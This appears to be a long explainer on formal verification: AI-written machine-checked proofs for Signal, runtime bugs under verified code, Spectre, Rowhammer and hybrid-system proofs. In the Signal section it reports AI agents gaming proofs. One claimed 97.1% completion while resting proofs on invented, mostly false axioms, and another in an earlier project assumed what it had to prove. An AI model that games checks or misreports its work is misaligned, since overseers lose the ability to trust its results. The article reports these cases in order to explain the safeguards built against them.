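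From the root key, the phones derive a chain of further keys. For each message they compute

(next chain key, message key) = hash(chain key)

and delete the old chain key. The hash is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, so nobody can get from today's chain key back to yesterday's. Cryptographers call a mechanism that turns only one way a ratchet. A second ratchet turns whenever the conversation changes direction. The phone that replies makes a new Diffie–Hellman pair, and both phones mix the new shared value into the root key. Together these are the Double Ratchet. Signal's present version, the Triple Ratchet, adds a quantum-resistant one called SPQR.

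### What a thief can do with stolen keys

Authentication means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's phone sent it. Suppose a thief steals Carol's keys and also controls the server. The thief can write to Bob as Carol, but still not as Alice. A specification has to list the thefts that do break the guarantee, for example like this:

accepts(Bob, Alice, m) implies sent(Alice, Bob, m) or stolen(keys of Alice or Bob)

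Alice's keys appear on the right because anyone who has them can do whatever her phone does. Bob's keys appear because someone who steals the secret half of his prekey can impersonate Alice to him. The only part of the root key that Alice computes with her identity secret is DH(Iₐ, P_b), and the thief can compute the same value from the stolen secret and Alice's public identity key. The thief can then make up the rest.

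Forward secrecy protects earlier messages. If an attacker records Alice's encrypted traffic from January on, then seizes her phone in June and extracts every key on it, the January traffic stays unreadable, because the phone has already deleted the keys for that traffic and nobody can run the hash backward. The attacker can still read any messages Alice has not deleted from the app.

Post-compromise security protects later messages after an attacker has stolen keys. Suppose a thief copies all the keys from Alice's phone on Monday and afterward can only listen. He can still read Bob's next reply, because Bob's phone combines its new secret with the key pair that the thief copied. Alice's phone then makes a new key pair. From her next message on, the keys depend on a secret created after the theft, so the thief can no longer read the conversation. A thief who can also alter traffic could replace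 Alice's new public key with his own and keep reading. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker does not interfere at the next key update. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), a news report on the work, includes this condition in its account of the theorem.

This recovery also applies only to a single session, and two phones may have several, so the conversation as a whole may not recover from a theft even if one session does. A phone may start a new session when messages stop decrypting, and someone who has copied Alice's identity key may be able to start one in her name. Said and Morio found this known attack again in their models of both Signal and WhatsApp Web.

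### Perfect boxes and bounded odds

Unlike a proof about a parser, which covers every input, a proof about a protocol has to cover every strategy an attacker might follow. It therefore needs a model of the attacker, and cryptographers use two such models.

The symbolic model treats encryption as a perfect box. Messages are expressions, not strings of bits, and the attacker has a set K of expressions that he knows. He sees everything on the network and can block, reorder or replace it. K grows only by fixed rules, such as these:

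- From enc(m, k) and k, he can get m.
- From m and k, he can make enc(m, k).
- From x, he can make hash(x).

No rule derives any part of m from enc(m, k) alone, or x from hash(x). Secrecy is an invariant, meaning that the secret message is not in K at the start and no step by the attacker or the phones can add it. In practice the invariant also has to cover every key that would decrypt the message. If a bug made a phone send k encrypted with a second key that the attacker had stolen, he could decrypt k and use it to decrypt the message. The proof would fail at the step where the phone sends k.

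Proofs in the symbolic model are comparatively easy to automate, but the model assumes perfect encryption, which real ciphers do not provide. A cipher that revealed whether a message begins with "yes" or "no" would be useless for many purposes, yet the symbolic model cannot represent such a partial leak, because in it the attacker either has an expression or does not.

The computational model works with actual bits. The attacker can be any program with a realistic limit on its running time, and cryptographers define security as a game. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The other side flips a coin, encrypts one of them and returns the result, and the attacker guesses which one it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the quantity of interest is the attacker's advantage:

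Adv = |Pr[correct guess] − ½|

The advantage is never exactly zero, since an attacker might hit on the key by luck. The proof shows instead how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a hard mathematical problem, such as finding gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ. The result is a bound that looks something like

Adv(breaking the protocol) ≤ N × Adv(solving Diffie–Hellman) + small terms

where N might be the number of sessions. To take round numbers, if the attacker's computers have a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of solving one Diffie–Hellman problem and there are a million sessions, the first term is about 2⁻⁸⁰, or one in 10²⁴. The proof takes the difficulty of the problem as given. The evidence for it is that people have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one, except on a quantum computer, where a fast method exists on paper.

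AlphaProof Code uses both models to prove different results. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs, which treat messages as real bits, cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security for the handshake with the Triple Ratchet, but only against attackers with conventional computers. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer, but it assumes that the underlying cryptography is perfect.

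SPQR is meant to let a conversation recover from a theft even if the thief has a quantum computer. The team proved that the protocol with SPQR is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet, but did not prove that it provides this recovery. Said and Morio point out that authentication in the handshake still depends on Diffie–Hellman, so a quantum computer might let someone impersonate Alice in a new conversation, though not read the old ones.

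### From the specification to 6.5 million lines

Five people did the proof work in four weeks without writing any of the proof by hand. They first wrote the specifications with AI models. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, identifies the models as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Human experts reviewed every specification. The specifications and definitions come to about 18,000 lines of Lean, about four times as many as a reader of the xv6 console theorem has to trust, not counting the processor model. They are longer because defining what an attacker may do, and which failures are allowed after which thefts, takes more words than defining what "echo" may print.

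Another 8,000 lines or so describe AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. The team linked libsignal into a small command-line program and compiled it with the standard Rust compiler. The theorems are about the resulting 560 kilobytes of machine code, which contain about 140,000 instructions. A proof at this level is laborious because a single step of the protocol, such as Bob's phone checking a signature before it uses the key, becomes a few thousand instructions that move numbers between registers and memory, and someone has to prove that these instructions check the signature.

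Gemini agents wrote the proof, which is about 6.5 million lines of Lean, or 46 lines per instruction. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, called the work "a good thing," but one of his readers, Clive Robinson, asked who would read it all. He estimated that an ordinary paperback has 10,000 lines, so the proof would fill 650 paperbacks. People only have to read the 26,000 trusted lines, or about two and a half paperbacks. The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of the code for human experts to look at again. That saves a great deal of time, but the experts depended partly on agents to tell them where to look.

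The last part of the system is a gate that accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the specification that people approved. It is meant to stop agents from assuming what they were supposed to prove, as one did in the xv6 project.

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, measured how often AI agents cheat on proofs when no program enforces the rules. Their agents worked on curve25519-dalek, the Rust library that does elliptic-curve arithmetic for Signal. In an early run, the agent reported that it had finished 97.1% of the proofs. A manual audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of them false, and that five more had broken proofs in neighboring modules. The agent's instructions forbade both. A program enforced only one rule, that the specification must not change, and that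 rule held through all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues then turned the other rules into automatic checks. When started afresh, the same model found correct versions of all 11 statements and proved them for $45, so the agent had not cheated for lack of ability.

Google DeepMind's team also tested whether its specification was strict enough to rule out real bugs. It put two vulnerabilities that Signal had fixed long ago back into separate copies of the code. The first made the program save an unsafe session state. The second broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. For each copy, the agents proved that the code violates one of the symbolic security theorems. A proof of insecurity has to exhibit an attack, so it is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove security, which might only mean that the agents stopped too soon. However, the team tested only two bugs and chose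 them itself.

The agents found no new vulnerability in the parts of Signal they verified. According to Antipov, they did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier published analysis of the Double Ratchet. Experts had written that analysis for other experts, and a human reader will accept "the other case is similar" where Lean requires a proof of that case.

### What the theorems leave out

The proofs assume that each basic cryptographic function behaves as specified. Other people have verified some of these functions. Sun and colleagues' improved system proved curve25519-dalek correct in 11.4 hours for $467, whereas the library's own developers had needed three people and five months. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, since it was given the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts. The proof is about Rust source code and uses a tool called Verus, while Google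 DeepMind's is about machine code and uses Lean. To join them, someone would have to show that both describe the same curve and that the compiler preserved the code's meaning.

The team did not verify key generation. If a phone picked its secret numbers from a short, predictable list, an attacker could try them all, even though every theorem about the later steps would still be true. This happened when Debian, a widely used version of Linux, made a faulty change to OpenSSL that left its users with guessable keys. The theorems also don't cover leaks through timing or power use, or other secrets in memory, so a forgotten copy of an old key there could undo forward secrecy.

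The largest assumption is that Alice and Bob already have each other's true identity keys. In reality, Alice's phone gets Bob's key from the server the first time she writes to him. A hostile server could send its own key instead, do the same to Bob, and pass messages between them while reading everything. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) added such an attacker to a symbolic model of Signal and used its tool to check six security properties, all of which failed. Users can detect this attack by comparing a number in the app, in person or over some other channel, but most people never do. In August, Signal added an automatic check of contacts' keys, which AlphaProof Code did not examine.

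The proof also does not cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, the servers, or sealed sender, which hides who sent a message. The machine-code theorems apply only if each person uses a single device, but many people link a laptop to their phone, and attackers have exploited this feature. If an attacker tricks Alice into linking the attacker's computer to her account, Signal correctly encrypts her messages for that computer, and the attacker can read them. The missing domain assumption is that every device on Alice's account belongs to her. Spyware on her phone can read her messages from the screen without a linked device.

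The theorems also don't cover what Signal's servers record about users, which can matter as much as the messages. On October 5, 2026, US prosecutors in Washington subpoenaed all account information for four phone numbers. Three had no Signal account. For the fourth, Signal handed over the account's creation time and the date it last connected, and published the papers. Signal says it stores no more than that. People outside the company can't prove this about a server they don't control, but a subpoena is a fairly serious test of the claim.

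The result also applies only to libsignal 0.105.4 compiled for Linux. The app on a phone contains a different binary, and WhatsApp uses its own modified library. *From Specs to Apps* describes a less laborious way to learn about such apps. Said and Morio's team modeled the protocol, used an automatic prover to show that the model keeps the initial root key secret, and then attached a runtime monitor to Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web. The monitor watches each message and each call to a cryptographic function, and raises an alarm if the model does not allow it at that point. The work on WhatsApp Web took three person-weeks, although the researchers had no model to start from. They found undocumented differences between WhatsApp's version of the Double Ratchet and Signal's.

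Unlike AlphaProof Code, monitoring examines the app that people use, but it covers only the observed runs, so it misses any fault that no test triggers. It also misses what the app does outside the monitored calls, such as storing a key where it shouldn't.

### Signal Shot and WireGuard

A second project, Signal Shot, is trying to verify the same library. It is a joint effort of Signal, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, represented by the physicist Max Tegmark. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) presented the plan on April 1, shortly before the project launched. A tool called Aeneas translates Signal's Rust source code into Lean, and people and AI systems then prove the translated code correct.

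A proof about source code is easier to follow than one about machine code, because variables still have names and types. It also applies to every processor the code is compiled for, including those in phones, but users have to trust the Rust compiler and Aeneas. A proof about machine code doesn't require that trust, but it is valid for only one file, and the next release of libsignal will be a different file. Agents kept the xv6 proof up to date without much trouble, but it is not yet known whether the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal will be as easy to maintain. Google DeepMind has not disclosed what the first version cost.

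De Moura cites work on zlib, a compression library, as evidence that the plan can work. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean, ran the library's tests on the new version, and proved that decompression recovers the original data at every compression level, for data under a gigabyte. As with Cedar, the only evidence that the Lean version matches the code people run comes from tests. For Signal, Aeneas is supposed to provide stronger evidence of this match.

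The first stage in the Beneficial AI Foundation's plan covers abstract models of the protocol and the attacker, including PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR. In June 2026, the Lean project still described Signal Shot as a "moonshot," so AlphaProof Code seems to have been the first to prove the guarantees it covers. The two projects are linked through CSLib, a Lean library of computer science that Signal Shot builds on. Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli, who lead the work at Google DeepMind, sit on its steering committee with de Moura. Google DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, and Signal Shot could presumably reuse some of the definitions.

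WireGuard, a protocol for virtual private networks, would be a smaller target. The version in the Linux kernel protects company networks and industrial control systems, and its handshake is only about 1,200 lines of C. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to verify those lines with AI in days or weeks. Galois is using Rocq, which has an established set of tools for C programs. A second company, Math, Inc., is attempting the same task in Lean, where the tools for C are newer.

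The aim is to prove that the code is memory safe and follows the WireGuard specification. This would prove less than Google DeepMind proved about Signal, because showing that the WireGuard protocol itself is secure would take a separate proof. Galois has announced the plan on the project's page but has not reported a result there. If the attempt fails, the two companies plan to publish a detailed account of where the tools or the AI fell short.

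## Failures below the level of the proof: a language runtime, Spectre and Rowhammer

Lean-zip is the rewritten zlib that de Moura presented as a model for Signal Shot. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved that decompression recovers any original smaller than one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack the library in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case seeing them made the agent give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, nearly 106 million runs in all, and wrote 48 malicious files modeled on past faults in zlib. It found no memory faults in the Lean code. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed.

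The agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that reserves memory and reads files for every compiled Lean program. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads a file into that space as if it held n bytes. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug.

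A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it. The file's header gives the length of the contents, and lean-zip passed that number to the runtime without comparing it with the size of the file. As with Heartbleed, the program relied on a length that the sender chose. A somewhat smaller false length made lean-zip request more memory than the computer had, and crash. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had written any theorems about the module that opens ZIP archives, where both problems began.

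The theorem is still true. In Lean's logic an array is a sequence of bytes with no address, and nothing has to reserve memory for it, so the proof has no step at which 24 + n could wrap. But the runtime is also a program that someone could verify. Its function for reserving memory would need the precondition n ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 25, and a proof of the archive module would then fail because nothing in that module establishes the precondition. A proof about compiled machine code, like the ones for xv6 and libexpat, covers any runtime code the program contains.

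A faulty runtime can also affect proofs. Lean's native_decide feature accepts the result of running compiled code as a step in a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was not at fault. Using native_decide adds an axiom to the theorem, which Lean shows when a user lists the theorem's axioms. The developers finished fixing the problem five days after the report.

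### Where verified systems had bugs

An older study found the same pattern. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
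| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a duplicated request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | a Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

Many of the bugs came from assumptions about the network. Chapar's protocol needs a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an old one, much as a delayed Enactor restored an old plan in Amazon's outage.

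The researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol errors. They found none, which is a good result for the proofs because mature unverified systems have many such errors, although three research prototypes are a small sample. The code and specifications where the bugs occurred typically came to only a few hundred lines, few enough to test thoroughly. The testing tools that Fonseca and colleagues built can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

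### Spectre

The processor is harder to deal with than a runtime. Proofs about machine code rely on a description of the instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, explains that these descriptions deliberately leave out timing, which lets manufacturers make faster chips that still run old programs.

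Much of the speed comes from caches, which hold recently used data close to the processor. A read from the cache takes a few clock cycles, while a read from main memory can take hundreds. Suppose a program reads a table at a position that depends on a secret. The read leaves part of the table in the cache, and another program on the same chip may be able to work out which part by timing its own reads. If the cache stores memory in 32-byte blocks, the timing can reveal all of the address that the first program read except the last five bits, which give the position within the block.

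Processors also save time by speculative execution. When a program reaches an "if," the value it needs to test may still be on its way from memory. The processor predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path. This undoes the mistake's effects on the registers and memory, but changes to the cache remain.

In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit this difference. One of them works even on a program with the kind of length check whose absence caused Heartbleed. The program reads a value from an array only if the requested position is inside the array, then uses that value to look something up in a second array. An attacker requests a position outside the first array. If the processor predicts that the check will succeed, it reads a secret from beyond the array's end and uses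 it for the second lookup. When the check fails, the processor discards both values, but the second lookup has already left a trace in the cache that depends on the secret.

A proof that this program is memory safe remains valid, because the forbidden read never happens in the model. A noninterference proof also remains valid, because two starting states that differ only in the secret lead to the same output, and the model contains no cache or clock in which a difference could appear. seL4's confidentiality theorem leaves out timing because its verification has no concept of time, as Heiser, Klein and Murray wrote in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019).

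### Contracts about leaks

One response is to extend the description of the instruction set with a leakage contract, which lists what each instruction may reveal. For example, a contract might allow every memory access to reveal its address and every multiplication to reveal its second number. This divides the proof of noninterference between programmers and chip designers. Let leaks(s) be everything the contract allows a program to reveal when it starts in state s, and timing(s) what an attacker can measure on the chip. The programmer proves that

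s ≈ t implies leaks(s) = leaks(t)

where s ≈ t again means that the two states differ only in secrets. The chip designer proves, for all programs and for runs that start with the same cache contents, that

leaks(s) = leaks(t) implies timing(s) = timing(t)

Together, these give noninterference even when the outsider can observe timing. Both are necessary. A program that waits one second if a secret bit is 0 and a hundred seconds if it is 1 leaks that bit on any processor.

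Reineke describes a simple processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, but only one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lets a division reveal its divisor is true of this processor, but one that lets it reveal only the number being divided is false, because 84 ÷ 1 takes 1 cycle and 84 ÷ 42 takes 32. A programmer who has the true contract must keep secrets out of divisors, but can ignore how the chip performs division.

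Cryptographers had followed an informal contract of this kind for years. They assumed that an attacker might learn which branches a program takes, which memory addresses it uses, and the inputs of any instruction whose timing varies, so they kept secrets out of all three. Spectre showed that modern processors reveal more than this, so some newer contracts also list what a program would reveal after the processor makes a wrong prediction.

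Proofs that a processor satisfies its contract exist only for fairly simple designs. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) give the most complete one in *Granite*. Their processor predicts branches, executes speculatively and handles interrupts. They proved in Rocq that its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on information that the cryptographers' contract allows to leak. They also verified an analysis tool that recognizes programs that meet the contract's requirements for software, and applied it to the encryption program Salsa20. The result is a single theorem about Salsa20 running on the circuit design. The contract does not appear in the theorem, so nobody has to trust that the contract is right.

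The processor has a minimal instruction set and runs one thread. The theorem does not cover power consumption, timing differences within a clock cycle, or attackers with physical access. It also applies only to the design, not to the chip a factory makes from it.

Commercial processors are much more complex, and their designs are secret, so researchers can only test them. They generate pairs of inputs that should look the same under a contract, run both on the chip, and compare the timing or cache state. According to Reineke, the tool Revizor rediscovered Spectre this way, and later work with the method found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Intel and Arm now offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever their data, but this does not rule out leaks through speculative execution.

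### Time protection

Leakage contracts help careful programmers protect their own secrets, but they do not stop a program written to leak, such as a browser extension that reads a password and signals it to a colluding program by using the cache heavily for a 1 and lightly for a 0. Ge (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that operating systems should prevent this, just as they keep programs out of each other's memory.

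The kernel can divide a large cache between programs by choosing which memory addresses each one gets. The caches inside a processor core are too small for this, so the kernel has to empty them whenever it switches programs. Emptying a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, and the delay could itself leak information, so the kernel must always wait as long as the slowest case would take.

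The x86 and Arm chips that Ge tested did not fully allow this. They had no instruction to clear some of their internal state, so no kernel could close every channel (Sison, 2026, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*). Researchers at ETH Zurich then added an instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. It clears all of this state and waits for a set time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, report that fence.t closed every known channel of this kind on that processor and needed only 0.4% more chip area.

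A proof of time protection cannot follow the exact order of memory accesses, because a processor may change it. Buckley and colleagues instead keep track of the set of addresses that a program, or the kernel working for it, might touch. If this set always stays inside the program's own share of memory,

touched(A) ⊆ share(A)

then program A cannot affect the timing of program B through the divided cache, whatever order the accesses come in. The team proved that a system with this invariant has time protection, provided that the hardware can clear and divide its caches as required. The theorem is for a single processor core and for programs that are not supposed to communicate at all.

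The proof that seL4 keeps the invariant is unfinished. The team's original method would have broken seL4's existing proofs in more than 685 places, so the team switched to one that disturbs them less. In September, Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the proof for the abstract specification was in progress and that students had begun extending it to the C code. PlanV, a Munich company, is to verify the circuit for fence.t, according to *Time Protection*, the project page of the research group Trustworthy Systems.

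### Rowhammer

A model can include caches and time, though describing them takes work. Rowhammer undermines a more basic assumption, that memory keeps a value until something writes a new one.

A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the computer must refresh every row of cells regularly, which in DDR5, the current generation of memory, means every 32 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it disturbs the rows beside it slightly. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, bits in a neighboring row can flip, even though the program has read only memory it is allowed to read.

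In the xv6 proof, the statement a ↦ 7 guarantees that no other core or device uses address a. During a Rowhammer attack, that may still be true while the 7 changes to a 5, which differs from it by one bit. If the flipped bit is in a page table, the attacker's program may gain access to memory that belongs to the kernel. The kernel's code is not at fault, and its proof is still valid for memory that works as the model describes.

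Memory has become easier to disturb as manufacturers have shrunk its cells. Taneja and Qureshi (2026) report in *From Fleet to Lab* that flipping a bit took about 140,000 accesses to one neighboring row in 2014. In 2020 it could take only 4,800 accesses to each of the two neighboring rows, and for recent DDR5 memory the figure is between 5,000 and 12,000. An attacker can make 620,000 accesses to one bank of memory between refreshes.

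Memory chips contain a defense that looks for rows with unusually many accesses and refreshes their neighbors early. It can follow only a few rows at a time, and manufacturers keep the details secret. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how the DDR5 version behaves and found access patterns that escape it. They flipped bits on all 15 devices they tested, all made by SK Hynix, and took full control of an ordinary computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. The chips' built-in error correction did not stop the attack, as The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* notes that the designers of such error correction never intended it as a security measure.

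Graphics cards are vulnerable as well. In 2026, two teams flipped bits in the memory of Nvidia cards and then took over the host computers. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* notes that the attack works only if the IOMMU, the unit that limits what memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default. A later attack, GPUBreach, works with the IOMMU on. According to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026), it corrupts the card's memory and then exploits memory-safety faults in the card's driver. Proving the driver memory-safe could rule out those faults, as long as the proof held for any contents of the card's memory.

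The most thorough defense is to count every access. *Loaded Dice* (2026) describes PRAC, an addition to the DDR5 standard that gives each row its own counter. When a counter reaches a limit, the memory chip signals the processor's memory controller to pause while the chip refreshes the rows at risk. Google, which helped develop the standard, writes that current DDR5 systems do not support PRAC. By Taneja and Qureshi's figures, PRAC slows computers by about 8.4% even without an attack. Data centers have begun to reuse memory from old servers, so vulnerable modules could stay in service for more than a decade.

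Microsoft has put a different defense, Sigries, into its Azure Cobalt 200 processor. Sigries normally counts accesses to the busiest rows. When there are too many busy rows to track, it switches to picking rows at random and refreshing their neighbors. Taneja and Qureshi found that switching back to counting can be unsafe, although Sigries' designers believed it was always safe. The counters restart from zero, but a row may already have had hundreds of accesses since its neighbors were last refreshed. They calculate that an attacker could cause a failure in about a second, whereas random selection alone would prevent one for 13 years on average. The exact times are uncertain because they had to estimate some of Sigries' settings, which Microsoft has not published.

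An attempt to prove Sigries correct would probably have exposed this mistake, because the proof would need an invariant that survives the switch. Taneja and Qureshi's own design, FiRM, limits the number of accesses in both modes and during the changes between them. A complete argument that such a defense works has two parts:

- Between refreshes of its neighbors, no row receives more than T accesses.
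- No cell in the memory flips after T accesses or fewer.

The first is a statement about a digital circuit, and a proof can settle it for every possible sequence of accesses. The second is a domain assumption about electric charge in billions of cells, which people can check only by measuring chips. Taneja and Qureshi set T at 3,000, which leaves a margin below the 5,000 others have measured.

Verification can therefore cover software more completely than hardware. Engineers could prove the correctness of Lean's runtime, then the compiler, and then a processor's circuit design. But whether a particular chip behaves as designed also depends on materials, manufacturing and temperature. The seL4 Foundation accepts that proofs will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means.

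Like tests, such measurements are limited to the chips and conditions that somebody tried. DDR5 memory had seemed more resistant to Rowhammer than DDR4. Phoenix showed that this was partly because earlier attacks could not stay synchronized with the chips' refreshes over thousands of cycles.

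## Aircraft collision avoidance and the mathematics of motion

A defense against Rowhammer depends on how many accesses every memory cell can withstand, which only measurement can establish. Safe braking also depends on a measured quantity, how quickly the brakes can slow the car on the road it is on. But a car keeps moving between its controller's checks, whereas a memory cell is supposed to stay the same while the program does something else. Even if the controller checks the distance to an obstacle ten times a second, the car can hit the obstacle between two checks.

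A cyber-physical system is a computer that senses and controls a physical process. To prove anything about the motion of such a system, engineers model it as a hybrid system, which combines the discrete steps of a program with continuous change over time. The proofs about the Little Bird helicopter's software needed no such model because they concerned memory and messages, not flight.

### Stopping before an obstacle

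Suppose a car is d meters from an obstacle and approaches it at v meters per second. Its brakes reduce the speed by b meters per second every second. With a prime for "rate of change," the motion during braking is

d′ = −v and v′ = −b

The car needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) meters. It therefore stops in time if v²/(2b) ≤ d, or

v² ≤ 2bd

This condition is an invariant of braking. To see why, take the margin 2bd − v² and work out how fast it changes:

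2b·d′ − 2v·v′ = −2bv + 2bv = 0

The margin stays constant while the car brakes, so if it is zero or more when braking begins, it stays zero or more, and d can never become negative. This argument covers infinitely many instants without a formula for the car's position over time.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car with b = 8 m/s² needs 400/16 = 25 meters to stop. With b = 4 it needs 50 meters. The proof is the same in both cases, so the correct value has to come from measurement. With good tires on dry asphalt, b is about 8, and rain can halve that. If the controller is programmed with b = 8 and starts braking 25 meters from the obstacle when b is actually 4, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

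A real controller also acts with a delay. Suppose it runs at least once every ε seconds and may either coast or brake:

```
repeat:
    if v² ≤ 2b(d − vε):  a := 0 or a := −b   (free choice)
    else:                a := −b
    for at most ε seconds, while v ≥ 0:
        d′ = −v,  v′ = a
```

The condition for coasting is stricter than before, because the car may travel another vε meters before the controller can brake. If the car coasts for t ≤ ε seconds, its speed stays v and its distance falls to d − vt. This is at least d − vε, so v² ≤ 2b(d − vt) still holds. If the car brakes, the margin stays constant. Either way, the invariant holds after each round of the loop, as it did in the copy function. With ε = 0.5, the car at 20 m/s needs 10 more meters, for a total of 35 meters on the dry road and 60 on the wet one.

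André Platzer developed a logic for programs of this kind, differential dynamic logic, and KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for it.

### Finding the invariant

No computer program can correctly determine, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach a given state, such as the car reaching the obstacle. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that the problem is undecidable even for some very simple models, in which every variable is a clock except for one stopwatch that can pause.

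The proof, which Mitra outlines in *Reachability analysis*, starts from a machine with two counters. The machine can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test for zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, so no program can decide for every such machine whether it halts. A hybrid system can simulate the machine because time has no smallest unit, so a clock can store any whole number n, for example as the value 1/2ⁿ. A program that decided which states a hybrid system can reach would therefore also decide which machines halt, so no such program can exist.

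The theorem rules out a method that works for every model, but a particular model can still have a proof, as the car does. Henzinger and colleagues found a class of models for which a computer can always decide whether the model is safe. In these models, each variable changes at a rate within limits that don't depend on the value of any variable, and the program must reset a variable whenever its limits change. The braking car is outside this class because the rate at which d changes depends on v.

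*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways designers get around the theorem. Some tools accept only simple kinds of motion, which lets them handle large systems. Others accept complicated motion but calculate only a short way ahead, because their numerical errors grow. At a 2025 competition for such tools, one task covered only 3.64 units of time. A proof in KeYmaera X can cover complicated motion, unlimited time, and symbols such as b in place of numbers, but an expert normally has to find the invariant.

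Kabra and colleagues gave this job to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model first describes the problem in words, then proposes a proof for KeYmaera X to run. If the proof fails, the model summarizes what went wrong and tries again. The researchers tested this on five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically, including a train with air brakes and the cooling of a nuclear power plant. GPT-5 proved all five, using at most eight runs and $24 in fees for each. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling problem. When the model received a full list of its earlier attempts instead of the summaries, it proved only two.

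One problem concerns a forest department that must keep x prey and y predators above minimum numbers forever. The populations follow a standard model from ecology:

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy

Here a, b, d and g are positive constants for births, deaths and hunting. The department can add animals, but only at unpredictable times, which may be years apart. The proof uses the fact that both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If the department brings the populations to exactly those numbers, they stay there however long it has to wait. GPT-5 found this equilibrium and used it to write a 49-line proof.

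The result is much weaker as advice to a forest department. The model treats populations as real numbers, so the right number of predators may be 12.4. The equations also leave out disease, weather and hunters. If the department misses the balance slightly, the populations in the model cycle and may fall below the minimum. KeYmaera X protects against a wrong proof by GPT-5, but it cannot check whether the equations accurately describe a real forest.

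The researchers also removed some of the starting assumptions and had the system work out when control is safe. For the car, this would mean deriving the condition v² ≤ 2b(d − vε). The system succeeded on four of the five problems.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

After several midair collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in the 1970s to develop TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a coming collision and tells them to climb or descend. TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, are designed to prevent a "near midair collision," in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

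ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table of scores. The designers computed the table from estimates of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and optimized it to avoid near collisions without alerting pilots too often. Nobody wrote down rules that explain the entries. The FAA sponsored a team that included Platzer to study the table while ACAS X was still in development. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) considered the table too large to verify directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they first proved, without using the table, in which situations each piece of advice is safe, and then compared the table with the result.

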